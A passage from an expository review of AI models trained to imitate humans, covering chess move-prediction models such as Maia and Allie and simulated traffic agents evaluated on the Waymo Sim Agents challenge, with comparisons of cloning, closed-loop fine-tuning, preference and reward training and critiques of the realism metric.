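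Zhang and colleagues organized online games that provide some evidence of this for Maia. Each opponent faced the Maia model nearest their rating. Against players rated about 1100, Maia performed like a 1251-rated player, which means it scored about 70% of the points. Against players rated about 2500, it performed at 2138, although its strongest model had learned from players in the 1900 band. The second figure is less reliable because Maia lost most of those games.

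Differences between rating systems probably do not explain the gap. Maia's training games mixed blitz, rapid and slower formats. A player with a given rapid rating is weaker than one with the same blitz rating, so the mixture should have made Maia weaker in blitz.

Allie's standard version, which samples its moves in the predicted proportions, performed at only 1134 against the 1100-rated players. This fits the majority-vote explanation, but Allie and Maia also differ in other ways, so a better test would compare sampling with always playing the top move in the same model. Zhang and colleagues did run a version of Allie that always played its top move, and it performed at 1799 against 1100-rated players, but they had set that version to play like a 2500-rated person. They also cite a 2024 study in which a transformer trained on human games played above the level of those games when it sampled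 at a low temperature, which favors the most likely moves.

Allie performed at 2136 against 2500-rated players, which shows that a program can also be weaker than its opponents. At high ratings, sampling reproduces strong players' good moves but also produces blunders that those players would have avoided by calculating. A program can therefore match a large share of human moves and still be too strong for one group of opponents and too weak for another.

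### Imitating individual players

Rating explains only part of how a person plays. Earlier work adapted Maia to particular people by training it further on their games, but its accuracy improved only with about 5,000 games per player, or roughly 1,000 hours of play. Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that much.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced this to 20 games with a method called Maia4All. They started from Maia-2 and replaced its rating embeddings with one embedding per person. They first trained the whole network on "prototype" players from all skill levels who had long game records. For a new player, a second network finds the most similar prototype and copies its embedding. Further training on the new player's 20 games then adjusts only that embedding, using the ordinary behavior-cloning loss. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%,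 while training Maia-2 directly on 20 games gave almost no improvement. The gain also supports the point about the ceiling, since some choices that look random for a rating group are predictable for one person.

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, found a conflict between accuracy and style. They trained a separate Maia-2 embedding for each of 16 leading players of the 20th century, among them Bobby Fischer, Mikhail Tal and Garry Kasparov. Maia-2 matched 45.0% of the players' moves before this training and 45.5% after it. Adding a search of 100 simulations reduced the match rate to 26.3%.

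To measure style, the team recorded the board before and after each move, reduced each pair to a point on a two-dimensional map, and divided the map into a 15-by-15 grid. They compared how often a player's moves and the model's moves fell into each cell, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 means no difference). Separate sets of games by the same player differed by 0.046 on average. The trained model differed from the players by 0.141 without search and 0.101 with it, so search brought the model's style closer to the players' but made its individual moves less accurate.

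The improvement is hard to interpret. A score of 0.101 is still more than twice the difference between two sets of the same player's games, and it equals the smallest difference the team found between two different players. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that part of the gain may come from the way search and the compressed map smooth out the distributions. A grid of 225 squares also groups many different moves together, so a model's moves can fall in the right squares and still be the wrong moves. The models also chose one move in each position from the player's real games and did not play whole games in that player's style.

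### What happens inside a model set to play badly

When Maia-2 receives a low rating, it predicts more mistakes. The rating might reduce the information about the board inside the network or change how that information affects the choice of move. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tests these two explanations on more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones.

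Researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the internal state of a network that predicts human moves. The probes were about 96% accurate at every rating setting. The researchers then retrained only the network's final layer, which turns the internal state into move probabilities, to choose the best move. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. In a separate test, amplifying internal features related to the relevant concept raised the share to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%.

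These results suggest that information needed for the better move is still present when the model plays badly. The team chose the positions because the rating changes the move in them, so the effect may differ in size in ordinary positions. The successful retraining also does not show that Maia-2 normally adjusts its level in the final layer.

A human beginner may fail to respond to a threat because they did not see it. Maia-2 can reproduce the mistake without the same cause, because it was trained only to assign the right probabilities to moves. This is enough for a sparring partner but may not be enough for a simulated student. Jiao and colleagues caution that beginner-like errors alone do not show that a simulation has a beginner's knowledge.

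### Training on comparisons

Maia, Maia-2, Allie and Maia-3 all learned from recorded games, not from people's judgments of which move or game looks more human. Monroe and colleagues also name no model trained on such judgments in their review of human-like chess programs, though one may exist outside the work they review. The gain in move-prediction accuracy from 51.6% to 57.1% came from better networks, more data and game history.

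Judges' comparisons would probably add little for single moves. A judge could estimate which of two moves a 1500-rated player would be more likely to make, but this can be counted directly from game records. Judges might add more by assessing whole games, because every program here was trained in open loop, on positions from human games rather than from its own play.

In a survey after the games, 28.9% of Allie's opponents strongly agreed that it played like a human, compared with 24.8% of Maia's. Many still complained about Allie's blunders late in the game. One player rated about 2000 thought a person would not have been as willing as Allie to exchange pieces when already a piece behind.

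Allie predicted human moves more accurately toward the end of recorded games, which seems to contradict the complaints about late blunders. This may be because the accuracy test uses endgames that people reached, while Allie's opponents saw endgames that Allie had reached through its own moves. Zhang and colleagues also note that the players knew they were facing a program and may have judged it more harshly. The researchers propose a Turing-style test in which players do not know whether their opponent is a program or a person of similar rating.

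## Simulated drivers trained on recorded traffic

A company that changes its self-driving software wants to know how the new version behaves around people before putting it on public roads. It can test the car cheaply and safely in thousands of simulated traffic scenes, but the results depend on how realistic the other road users are. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli et al., 2026), popular simulators either move the other vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded traffic.

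Replayed drivers cannot react to what the test car does. If new software brakes at a junction that the car drove straight through in the recording, the driver behind keeps the recorded speed and hits the car. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, point out that replay makes people look more aggressive than they are, because replayed drivers never give way. Simulated drivers that follow simple rules are too accommodating, so an aggressive test car could look safe among them.

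Simulated drivers should also make human mistakes. Some real drivers are distracted, and Montali and colleagues expect a poor driving program to collide with simulated road users in certain situations. If every simulated driver were alert and evasive, the simulation would hide the program's faults. The aim is therefore for simulated drivers to do each thing as often as people do.

### How the Waymo challenge measures realism

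Waymo, a self-driving car company, opened the challenge in March 2023 to give researchers a common test for simulated road users. It uses scenes that Waymo's cars recorded in real traffic. An entrant's program receives a map, the traffic lights and 1.1 seconds of recorded movement. It must then continue the scene for 8 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second, for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, including the Waymo car itself. It does this 32 times for each of about 44,500 test scenes. Entrants can train on about 487,000 other scenes, which include the real continuations.

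The rules require a closed loop, meaning the program must use the updated scene before every step. The Waymo car also needs a separate policy, so that a developer could later replace that policy with different driving software. Waymo checked entries against these rules by reading the teams' reports, and several entries in 2023 did not fully comply.

Measuring the distance between the simulated and the recorded future would be a poor test, because a driver at a junction usually has several reasonable options. The challenge instead estimates how probable the recorded future is, given the 32 simulated ones. It does so separately for nine features of each road user's behavior:

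- speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration
- distance to the nearest object, collisions, and the time until a collision with the vehicle ahead if neither changes speed
- distance to the edge of the road, and whether the road user leaves the road

Take the speed of one car. The 32 rollouts of 80 steps each produce 2,560 simulated speeds, which the evaluation program sorts into a histogram. Suppose that at one moment the recorded speed falls in a bin that holds 8 of every 32 simulated speeds, and at another moment in a bin that holds 2 of every 32. The likelihoods are 0.25 and 0.0625. The program averages their logarithms and converts the result back, which gives the geometric mean:

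√(0.25 × 0.0625) = 0.125

The ordinary average would be 0.156. A geometric mean falls sharply when one of its values is close to zero, so a simulator loses a lot by leaving almost no room for something the person did. (The program adds 0.1 to the count in every bin, so that an empty bin does not reduce the whole result to zero.)

Collisions and road departures are scored differently, because each rollout gives only a yes or no for each road user. If the real car stayed on the road and the simulated car did so in 30 of 32 rollouts, the likelihood is about 0.94. The final realism score is a weighted average over features and scenes, with collisions and road departures counting double.

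Even an exact copy of the recorded data cannot score 1 overall. A car that spends half of the 8 seconds in one speed bin and half in another gets a speed likelihood of 0.5 at every moment, even if all 32 rollouts copy the recording. Montali and colleagues submitted such copies as a reference. The copies scored 1.000 on collisions, 0.561 on speed and 0.722 overall. The team treats 0.722 as a practical upper limit for that version of the score.

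Variety raises the score. Montali and colleagues found that the same forecasting model scored 0.338 when they repeated its most likely future 32 times and 0.421 when they sampled a different future for each rollout.

### Traffic as a language

Most entrants in 2023 adapted traffic-forecasting models trained in open loop, which performed worse when they had to act on their own output. The forecasting model that scored 0.338 made a new decision ten times per second, and its score rose to 0.575 when it decided only twice per second. The winning entry, MVTE, scored 0.645 and was the only one the challenge organizers credit with closed-loop training.

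From 2024, the leading entries borrowed the method of language models. SMART, published that year, predicts traffic in the way a chatbot predicts words. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, which builds on it, describes how it works:

1. The developers collect short movements from recorded traffic and group them into 2,048 typical ones, each half a second long. These are the tokens, which play the part of words. One might be a gentle left turn at low speed, another a hard stop.
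2. A transformer network reads the map and the movements of all road users so far. For each road user, it gives a probability for every one of the 2,048 tokens.
3. Training uses the behavior-cloning loss, with the token closest to the person's real movement as the recorded action.
4. To simulate, the program draws one token for each road user, moves everyone, and repeats. Eight seconds take 16 rounds.

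A list of token probabilities can represent a fork where 70% of drivers go one way and 30% go the other, whereas a model that predicts one average movement might steer between the two roads. But road users draw their tokens independently in each round, so two cars can enter the same gap at once, and neither can respond until the next round.

### Closed-loop training without a judge

SMART learns in open loop, and DAgger is hard to apply to traffic, as explained earlier. A simulated driver could instead correct itself by steering back toward the recorded path, but only if it has not taken a different route. If the recorded driver turned left and the simulated one went straight, steering back toward the recorded position makes no sense.

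*Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* solves this with a method called CAT-K, short for "closest among top-K". It starts from a SMART model that has already learned by ordinary cloning, and then repeats the following steps on recorded scenes:

1. For each road user, list the K tokens that the policy considers most likely. The team used K = 32.
2. From these, pick the token that brings the road user closest to its recorded position half a second later, and move it there.
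3. Continue from the new position until the end of the scene. The rollout contains the policy's own small errors but follows the same general course as the recording.
4. At every position along the way, search all 2,048 tokens for the one that leads closest to the next recorded position. This token is the correction.
5. Train the policy on these corrections with the usual behavior-cloning loss.

With K = 1, the rollout always follows the policy's most likely token, and with K = 2,048 it follows the recording as closely as the tokens allow, which amounts to ordinary cloning. On a sample of 880 validation scenes, the cloned model scored 0.7581, and further cloning raised this to 0.7590. CAT-K reached 0.7616 with K = 32 and scored similarly with values from 16 to 64, but K = 5 lowered the score to 0.7423. Training on rollouts sampled freely from the policy's five most likely tokens, without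 regard to the recording, scored only 0.6478.

On the 2024 leaderboard, the score of a SMART model with 7 million parameters rose from 0.7591 to 0.7702, overtaking a 102-million-parameter version at 0.7614. Most of the increase came from rebuilding the token list from more recordings and tuning the training settings, which brought plain cloning to 0.7671. CAT-K itself added the remaining 0.0031, a small gain but larger than the 0.0023 that the original SMART gained from being 14 times as big.

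CAT-K needs no comparisons and no reward. The policy learns from its own rollouts, and the recordings supply every correction.

### Reference points and changes in the score

SUMO is an open-source traffic simulator with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters. It moves vehicles by written rules for following other vehicles, changing lanes and crossing junctions. Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, converted Waymo's scenes into SUMO's format and entered SUMO in the 2024 version of the challenge. Liang had to add rules, for example to keep parked cars from driving off when the simulation began.

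*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists published scores, the highest of which come from the 2025 challenge. Its table also includes a simulator in which everyone keeps their last speed and direction.

| Simulator | 2023 score, corrected | 2024 score | Listed by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 0.287 | | 0.3985 |
| SUMO | | 0.6532 | |
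| MVTE, the 2023 winner | 0.645 | 0.7302 | |
| SMART, 8 million parameters | | 0.7511 | |
| SMART, 7 million, with CAT-K | | 0.7702 | |
| TrajTok | | | 0.7852 |
| SMART-R1 | | | 0.7855 |
| The recorded data itself | 0.722 | | 0.8330 |

SMART-R1 adds reinforcement learning, which the next section covers.

Scores from different columns are not comparable, because Waymo has changed the calculation. *The 2nd Place Solution for 2023 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Qian, Xiu and Tian, 2023) reported a score of 0.4697. In December 2023 Waymo corrected how it computes collisions and road departures, and the same entry now scores 0.608. MVTE scored 0.645 under Waymo's 2023 calculation and 0.7302 under the 2024 one, although its simulated traffic changed little, if at all. In both lists, the best of its 32 rollouts was on average about 1.7 meters from the recorded positions. The 2025 version also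 counts vehicles that run red lights.

Lu and colleagues' table mixes versions. Its scores for two older models are identical to those models' 2024 scores, and its figure for the recorded data comes from a 2024 paper. The gap of about 0.05 between the scores of SMART-R1 and the recorded data is therefore only a rough estimate of the room left for improvement.

Liang notes that SUMO reaches 86.9% of the realism score of the best model in his comparison. That percentage makes the two look closer than they are, because a simulator in which nobody steers or brakes already scores about 0.4 on realism.

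### What the realism score misses

The evaluation pools all 80 time steps into one histogram, so it does not measure when something happened. If a real car slows down, stops for two seconds at a stop sign and drives on, a simulated car that makes the same stop 20 meters too early has the same speeds and accelerations in a different order, and scores just as well on those features. Montali and colleagues chose pooling so that a simulated driver would not have to do everything at the same instant as the real one. Without pooling, the evaluation would penalize a human-like stop that came half a second late.

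The features also have separate histograms, so the score can miss unusual combinations. For example, people drive fast and follow other cars closely, but they seldom do both at once. The score catches this combination only because it includes a time-to-collision feature. Red lights did not count toward the score until 2025. Liang lists other human behavior that SUMO cannot produce, such as inching forward in a queue to signal intent, three-point turns and jaywalking, and none of the nine features measures these directly. The weights were also set by hand, and Waymo doubled those for collisions and road departures to promote safety, not because they matter more to resemblance.

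A less obvious problem follows from the published formula. Within a scene it averages logarithms over time, but across scenes it averages the likelihoods themselves. Suppose, for simplicity, that every scene contained one car, that 5% of the recorded cars had a collision, and that nothing in the first second showed which ones. A simulator whose cars collide in 5% of rollouts gives the real outcome a likelihood of 0.95 in most scenes and 0.05 in the rest:

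0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

A simulator whose cars never collide averages about 0.95, which is higher than the score of a simulator whose drivers are more like people. Averaging logarithms across scenes as well would reverse this ranking. Move-matching accuracy in chess can also give a higher score to less human-like play.

Entrants tried to remove collisions. Qian and colleagues' program searched for combinations of movements in which nobody collided, and another entry sampled a new future whenever it predicted a crash. Montali and colleagues note that this matches what people would prefer to see but could exclude rare events that happen in real driving. They suspect that the recordings contain too few collisions or that the score has some limitation.

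Finally, the score covers only 8 seconds. Liang extended the simulations to 60 seconds and compared SUMO with SMART. Collision rates were similar (0.0047 for SUMO and 0.0035 for SMART), but SMART's road users left the road almost three times as often (0.0206 against 0.0073). About 50 seconds into one scene, SMART's left-turning cars failed to yield to oncoming traffic, and several collided. SUMO scored far lower on realism over 8 seconds, and it is stable partly because its rules keep vehicles on a fixed road network.

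### Counting abnormal behavior

The official realism score also leaves out some road users. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares a selected set, which favors road users that Waymo's sensors tracked for a long time. The paper instead checks all moving road users for abnormal events in a random 2% of the validation scenes, and counts the scenes with at least one such event.

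| Traffic | Scenes with a collision | Scenes with someone off the road | Scenes with a traffic-light violation | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 5.2% | 14.4% | 20.7% | |
| SMART | 15.1% | 19.1% | 38.8% | 0.7630 |
| CAT-K | 15.7% | 19.5% | 36.5% | 0.7647 |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 10.8% | 16.6% | 26.6% | 0.7189 |

The figures for recorded traffic are surprisingly high, partly because Wang and colleagues use strict definitions. A vehicle with one corner over the road's edge counts as having left the road, and standing still at a green light counts as a violation. Many of the recorded "collisions" are probably tracking errors that make two vehicles appear to overlap. The comparison with the simulators is still informative, because the same tests apply to both. Scenes with a collision are about three times as common in SMART and CAT-K as in the recordings. CAT-K has a slightly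 higher realism score than SMART but no fewer scenes with collisions.

Wang and colleagues propose CRAFT as a remedy. They had the CAT-K model continue 15,000 recorded scenes 32 times each. A program then marked every step of every road user as normal or abnormal, using six rules that cover collisions, unexplained stops, traffic lights, leaving the road, driving the wrong way and jerking back and forth. An evaluator network learned from these marks, partly by comparing rollouts of the same scene with the formula that reward models use. During simulation, the evaluator gives each of the 32 most likely tokens a score between 0 and 1, and the simulator multiplies the token's probability by exp(2 × score). This is the KL-penalty formula from earlier with b = 0.5. No person judged any of the rollouts, so the results do not show what human comparisons could add.

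CRAFT brought all three rates of abnormal events closer to those in recorded traffic, but the realism score fell by 0.046. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the score itself, which they say rewards matching the recording even when the recorded behavior makes no sense in the simulated scene.

Their other measurements suggest that the simulator also lost variety. With plain CAT-K, the average rollout was 3.88 meters from the recorded positions, and the best of 32 was 1.99 meters away. With CRAFT, the average improved to 3.55 meters, but the best of 32 worsened to 3.34. When the best rollout is hardly better than the average one, the rollouts are probably much alike. Among the score's components, the group for speed and turning fell most, from 0.459 to 0.342, which is also the group near-identical rollouts would lower most. A fixed score for single behaviors can reduce variety in this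 way, as the fork example showed.

Wang and colleagues mainly criticize the recordings. In one scene, a driver slowed down, probably for something ahead that Waymo's sensors did not pick up, and vanished from the recording after about 4 seconds. The CAT-K model also slowed the car, then stopped it in the middle of an empty road. With CRAFT, the car kept moving. The stop received a higher realism score (0.612) than the car that kept moving (0.510).

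A model trained on many recordings that leave out why the driver braked learns that people sometimes brake for no visible reason. More recordings from a single car's sensors would have the same gap, but overhead cameras could capture more of what each driver was responding to.

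## Rewards and comparisons added to simulated drivers

Wang and colleagues found that scenes with a collision were about three times as common in cloned traffic as in recorded traffic. Anyone watching a simulation can spot a crash, so collisions are a good test of whether training on judgments improves a model that has already learned by imitation. Several teams have trained cloned traffic models further on rankings or rewards. Most of them describe this as aligning the model with human preferences, but only one team described here asked people what they preferred. The others computed the rankings or rewards from recordings.

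### People picking the most realistic scene

Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, call their method TrafficRLHF. They started from CTG, a diffusion model, which generates movement by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. CTG had learned from nuScenes, a set of 5.5 hours of driving recorded in two cities. It also accepts guidance, so a developer can steer it toward avoiding collisions or reaching a chosen point. The method has four steps:

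1. CTG, guided to avoid collisions, generates five continuations of each of 500 recorded scenes.
2. A labeler picks the most realistic of the five or says that none looks real. If none does, the recording takes the place of the winner.
3. A reward model learns to score the winner above the other scenes, using the comparison formula from the first section.
4. CTG trains further on its original objective plus the reward, multiplied by 0.1.

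The team tested the result on 100 other scenes, each simulated for 10 seconds. The failure rate is the average share of road users in a scene who collide or leave the road. Realism deviation uses the Wasserstein distance to compare histograms of simulated and recorded forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes). This distance depends on how much of one histogram has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Lower is better for both measures.

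| Guidance | Failure rate, before → after | Realism deviation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 0.271 → 0.054 | 0.569 → 0.376 |
| Stay on the road | 0.455 → 0.214 | 0.501 → 0.392 |
| Drive at a target speed | 0.179 → 0.156 | 0.855 → 0.732 |
| Keep to a speed limit | 0.165 → 0.152 | 0.359 → 0.361 |
| Reach a goal point | 0.387 → 0.341 | 0.564 → 0.734 |

Under no-collision guidance, failures fell by 80% and the simulated accelerations moved closer to the recorded ones. This is the best evidence in driving that human comparisons can make a cloned policy more human-like. With guidance toward a goal point, failures fell slightly but realism became clearly worse. Cao and colleagues suggest that the goal guidance outweighed the reward. The largest improvement came under the guidance that produced the scenes for the labelers.

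The experiment does not show that CTG had already learned all it could from demonstrations. More than a quarter of its road users failed even with collision-avoidance guidance, and the team did not test whether closed-loop training on the recordings would have worked as well. The human feedback was also partly demonstration, because the recording counted as the preferred scene whenever no generated scene looked real. The paper does not report how often that happened. The team did not compare its method with a simple program that penalizes collisions, and no new judges watched the improved traffic.

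The dataset was small. The reward model's accuracy leveled off quickly, and its results varied more as the team added examples, possibly because of overfitting, so the team used a reward model trained on only 200 samples. Although the labelers had judged only CTG's scenes, this reward model also helped two other traffic models, lowering the failure rate from 0.314 to 0.23 in BITS and from 0.39 to 0.22 in TrafficGen. A reward model that had mainly learned to recognize crashes and road departures would transfer this way, because every traffic model produces them.

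### Rankings computed from recordings

People take longer to compare traffic simulations that contain more road users. Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, asked five people to rank 500 pairs of simulations by realism. On average, a pair with one road user took 0.7 seconds, a pair with 20 took 9.8 seconds, and a pair with 80 took 42.1 seconds. At these rates, ranking the data for their main experiment would have taken one person an estimated 633 days.

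DPA-OMF, a method developed at Waymo, needs no human raters. A cloned model with a million parameters generates 64 rollouts of each training scene. A program measures how far each rollout is from the recording, then pairs the 16 closest with the 16 farthest to make 16 rankings.

The distance uses five features of each road user at each moment: whether it is in a collision (weight 10), its distance to the road's edge (5), its clearance to others (2), its control effort (1) and its speed (1). The program matches moments in the rollout to moments in the recording to minimize the total difference in features. This is called optimal transport, and the Wasserstein distance comes from the same idea.

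Suppose a recorded car has speeds of 10, 0, 0 and 10 at four moments. Simulated car A has speeds of 10, 10, 0 and 0, so it makes the same stop later. Car B drives at 5 throughout. Compared moment by moment, both cars are off by an average of 5. Optimal transport can match A's two stationary moments to the recorded stationary ones and its two fast moments to the recorded fast ones, so A's distance is 0. B's distance is still 5, because each of its speeds differs from every recorded speed by 5.

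The rankings train the policy directly, without a separate reward model. A rollout's score is based on the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the original cloned model. The usual comparison formula converts two rollouts' scores into the probability that one beats the other, and training adjusts the policy to raise that probability for the rollout closer to the recording.

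| Training after cloning | Realism score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.721 |
| DPA-OMF | 0.739 |
| Same method, ranked by position error | 0.714 |
| Recording ranked above every generated rollout | 0.720 |
| Cloning the 32 closest rollouts, with no rankings | 0.723 |

Further training that ranked rollouts by position error made the model worse. Tian and Goel found that position error tracks realism only while rollouts are far from realistic. Once they are more realistic, getting closer to the recorded positions hardly raises the realism score. Cloning the rollouts closest to the recording helped little because it also made bad rollouts more likely. This may be because the same model produced both kinds and they resembled each other.

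The rankings also depend on which features the designers choose to measure closeness to the recordings. The score was 0.724 with collisions alone, 0.710 with speed alone and 0.705 with control effort alone.

Training on too few rankings, an average of half a ranking per scene or roughly 240,000 across the training set, moved the policy away from the cloned model and made it less realistic. With more rankings, moving the same distance made it more realistic, though moving even further eventually lowered realism again. Tian and Goel attribute this to overfitting to an incomplete signal. A few hundred human judgments could cause the same problem, though TrafficRLHF also kept its original training objective, which may have prevented this.

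### When the judge learns the wrong difference

Treating every generated rollout as bad and every recording as good is close to what a discriminator does. It did not help in this experiment. Tian and Goel explain that cloning had already made the recordings far more probable than any rollout. Training on "recording beats rollout" pairs made the recordings even more probable but barely changed the probabilities of the better and worse rollouts. The resulting model gave the better rollout in a pair the higher probability 52% of the time, hardly more than chance, compared with 84% for DPA-OMF.

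In a separate test, they trained a discriminator that distinguished recordings from rollouts with 83% accuracy. It relied heavily on smoothness, because real vehicles move smoothly and the model's vehicles often zigzag slightly. When the team used it to compare pairs of generated scenes, it gave a zigzagging but otherwise human-like scene a 19% chance of being preferred, and a smooth scene with a vehicle stuck on the road an 88% chance.

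Discriminators can still work in traffic if their design limits what affects their output. *DecompGAIL* (2025) describes a version of GAIL that judges a road user's fit with the scene separately from its interactions with neighbors. This reduces how much the reward is distorted by events that have little to do with that road user, such as interactions between two of its neighbors. The paper reports state-of-the-art realism on Waymo's 2025 benchmark, using a reward signal that comes entirely from recordings.

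### Rewarding closeness and penalizing collisions

A simpler option is to write a reward by hand. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, gave each simulated road user a reward at every step equal to

−(distance from its recorded position) − λ · (1 if it is in a collision, otherwise 0)

where λ sets how much a collision costs. Collisions are rare in recordings, so cloning discourages them only indirectly, and the second term makes the cost explicit. The team reports better overall results on Waymo's benchmark and fewer collisions.

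The first term penalizes a simulated driver for taking a different road from the recorded one, even where many people take it. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) add in *RLFTSim* that a simulated car in a dangerous situation may have no realistic way to return quickly to the recorded path. In their test, a reward based on position error alone did not improve the realism score (0.7801, compared with 0.7804 for the cloned model).

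Peng and colleagues also tested whether further training made their simulated drivers better for evaluating driving software. They built 64 driving programs of varying quality, ran each one among the simulated drivers, and compared the results with a reference ranking. The further-trained drivers gave more accurate evaluations than the cloned ones. However, the reference came from running the programs among replayed traffic, which cannot react to them. The team considered replay the most neutral choice, but a simulator's results could match this reference more closely without its drivers responding more like people do.

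### Reinforcement learning on the realism score

Two newer methods use the Waymo realism score as the reward. That score is a single number for a whole group of rollouts, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs feedback on which rollouts raised it.

RLFTSim solves this by leaving out one rollout at a time. If S₋ᵢ is the group's score without rollout i, that rollout's reward is

rᵢ = (average of all the S₋ⱼ) − S₋ᵢ

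Suppose a group has four rollouts, as in RLFTSim's training. The score is 0.78 without rollout A, 0.76 without B, and 0.77 without C or without D, so the average is 0.77. A gets −0.01 because the group scores better without it, and B gets +0.01 because the group scores worse without it. C and D get 0. The rewards always add up to zero.

Unlike a fixed score for single behaviors, this reward depends on what the other rollouts did. If the recorded driver turned right and only one of four rollouts did so, that rollout gets the credit. Ahmadi and colleagues also show that the reward becomes less noisy as the group grows, because its variance falls with the square of the number of rollouts. If each rollout is instead scored on its own and the average score of the others is subtracted, the reward stays about equally noisy at any group size.

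The best policy under the score still doesn't quite match human proportions. Imagine that the two roads at the fork lead to completely different speeds, so that the likelihood of a recorded choice equals the share q of rollouts that made it. With one car per scene, the best simulator always goes left, just as the simulator without collisions scored best in the earlier example. With n independent cars in each scene, the geometric mean within the scene changes this, and the best odds of left to right become

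(0.7/0.3)^(n/(n − 1))

With two cars, the best simulator goes left 84% of the time. With nine, the most Waymo scores in one scene, it goes left 72% of the time, close to the human 70%. By the same calculation, if 5% of recorded road users had a collision, 3.5% would have one in the best simulator's nine-car scenes. This simplified calculation suggests that training on the score leads to traffic slightly more uniform and safer than real traffic.

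Ahmadi and colleagues started from a cloned SMART model, kept it close to the original with a KL penalty, and compared several rewards. The figures below come from a fifth of the validation scenes:

| Reward | Realism score | Road users in a collision | Road users off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cloned model) | 0.7769 | 5.67% | 15.14% |
| Realism score, leaving one out | 0.7818 | 4.53% | 14.71% |
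| Penalty for collisions and leaving the road | 0.7769 | 4.51% | 13.95% |
| The same penalty plus position error | 0.7788 | 4.93% | 14.73% |

The penalty for collisions and road departures removed at least as many of these faults as the realism reward did, but the overall score on the full validation set fell from 0.7804 to 0.7786. The score for behavior relative to the road also fell. One possible reason is that people sometimes drive outside the mapped road, for example to enter a driveway, and the penalty discourages this along with real mistakes. On the full set, the leave-one-out reward reached 0.7830 and scoring each rollout alone reached 0.7821. The differences are small but statistically significant in a paired test over 44,097 scenes.

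### Why SMART-R1 returns to supervised training

Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, use a simpler reward for their model, SMART-R1. They subtract a fixed threshold of 0.77 from the realism score, because the model already scored about 0.77 on average. Training with this reward and a KL penalty makes rollouts that score above the threshold more likely and the others less likely.

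The "R1" in SMART-R1 refers to DeepSeek-R1, a language model whose developers alternated supervised and reinforcement learning. SMART-R1 does the same. After ordinary cloning, it is trained with CAT-K, which uses the recordings to correct the policy's own rollouts, then with reinforcement learning, then with CAT-K again. Pei and colleagues explain that the last stage counters forgetting. Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward whatever raises the score, which can make it lose parts of the recorded distribution, and training on the recordings restores them.

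| Training after cloning | Realism score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7725 |
| CAT-K | 0.7734 |
| CAT-K twice | 0.7730 |
| CAT-K, then reinforcement learning | 0.7740 |
| CAT-K, reinforcement learning, CAT-K | 0.7746 |

The order of the results fits the explanation, but the differences are tiny and come from 2% of the validation scenes, about 880. Scaling up the standard error that Ahmadi and colleagues report for the full set gives about 0.002 for a sample this size, as large as the whole range in the table. Comparing models on the same scenes reduces this noise, and earlier work found that the small sample leads to the same conclusions as the full set, but Pei and colleagues do not report a significance test.

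Their other experiments show that reinforcement learning can easily make a good imitator worse. Three standard algorithms lowered the CAT-K model's score from 0.7734. PPO, which many language-model developers have used, reduced it to 0.7611. GRPO, which rewards rollouts relative to their group, reduced it to 0.7701, and DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse outputs, reduced it to 0.7682. The team's own method also scored below 0.7734 when they set the threshold to 0.78 or made the KL penalty ten times weaker or stronger.

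On Waymo's 2025 test, SMART-R1 scored 0.7858, and Ahmadi and colleagues report 0.7867 for RLFTSim. For that figure, they assume perfect behavior at traffic lights for every model, because older entries lack that component. Under the same assumption, SMART-R1 also scores 0.7867.

### What improved

The realism score combines three groups of features, so the published figures show where each method improved. In the 2025 version, speed and turning count for 20%, behavior toward other road users for 45%, and behavior relative to the road and traffic lights for 35%. Two of the features, collisions and road departures, make up half of the total.

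| Method | Compared with | Speed and turning | Other road users | Road and traffic lights | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA-OMF | Its cloned model | −0.002 | +0.008 | +0.052 | +0.018 |
| RLFTSim | Cloned SMART | +0.0073 | +0.0040 | +0.0030 | +0.0043 |
| RLFTSim | CAT-K | −0.0004 | +0.0023 | +0.0005 | +0.0011 |
| SMART-R1 | CAT-K | +0.0013 | +0.0004 | +0.0024 | +0.0012 |

Nearly all of DPA-OMF's gain comes from the road group, and its vehicles' speeds and turns became no more human-like. About a third of RLFTSim's gain over the cloned model comes from improved ordinary motion, but CAT-K improved motion slightly more, using only corrections from recordings. RLFTSim's gain over CAT-K is almost entirely in behavior toward other road users. When each component's change is multiplied by its weight, road departures account for about 60% of SMART-R1's gain over CAT-K and collisions for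 another 14%.

This suggests that closed-loop training on recordings accounts for most of the improvement in how simulated people drive from moment to moment, while the rewards mainly reduce crashes and road departures. Reducing these makes the traffic more human-like as long as they are still more common than in real traffic. *RLFTSim*'s comparison of rewards does not give the rates for recorded traffic, so it cannot show whether 4.53% is closer to the human rate or already below it.

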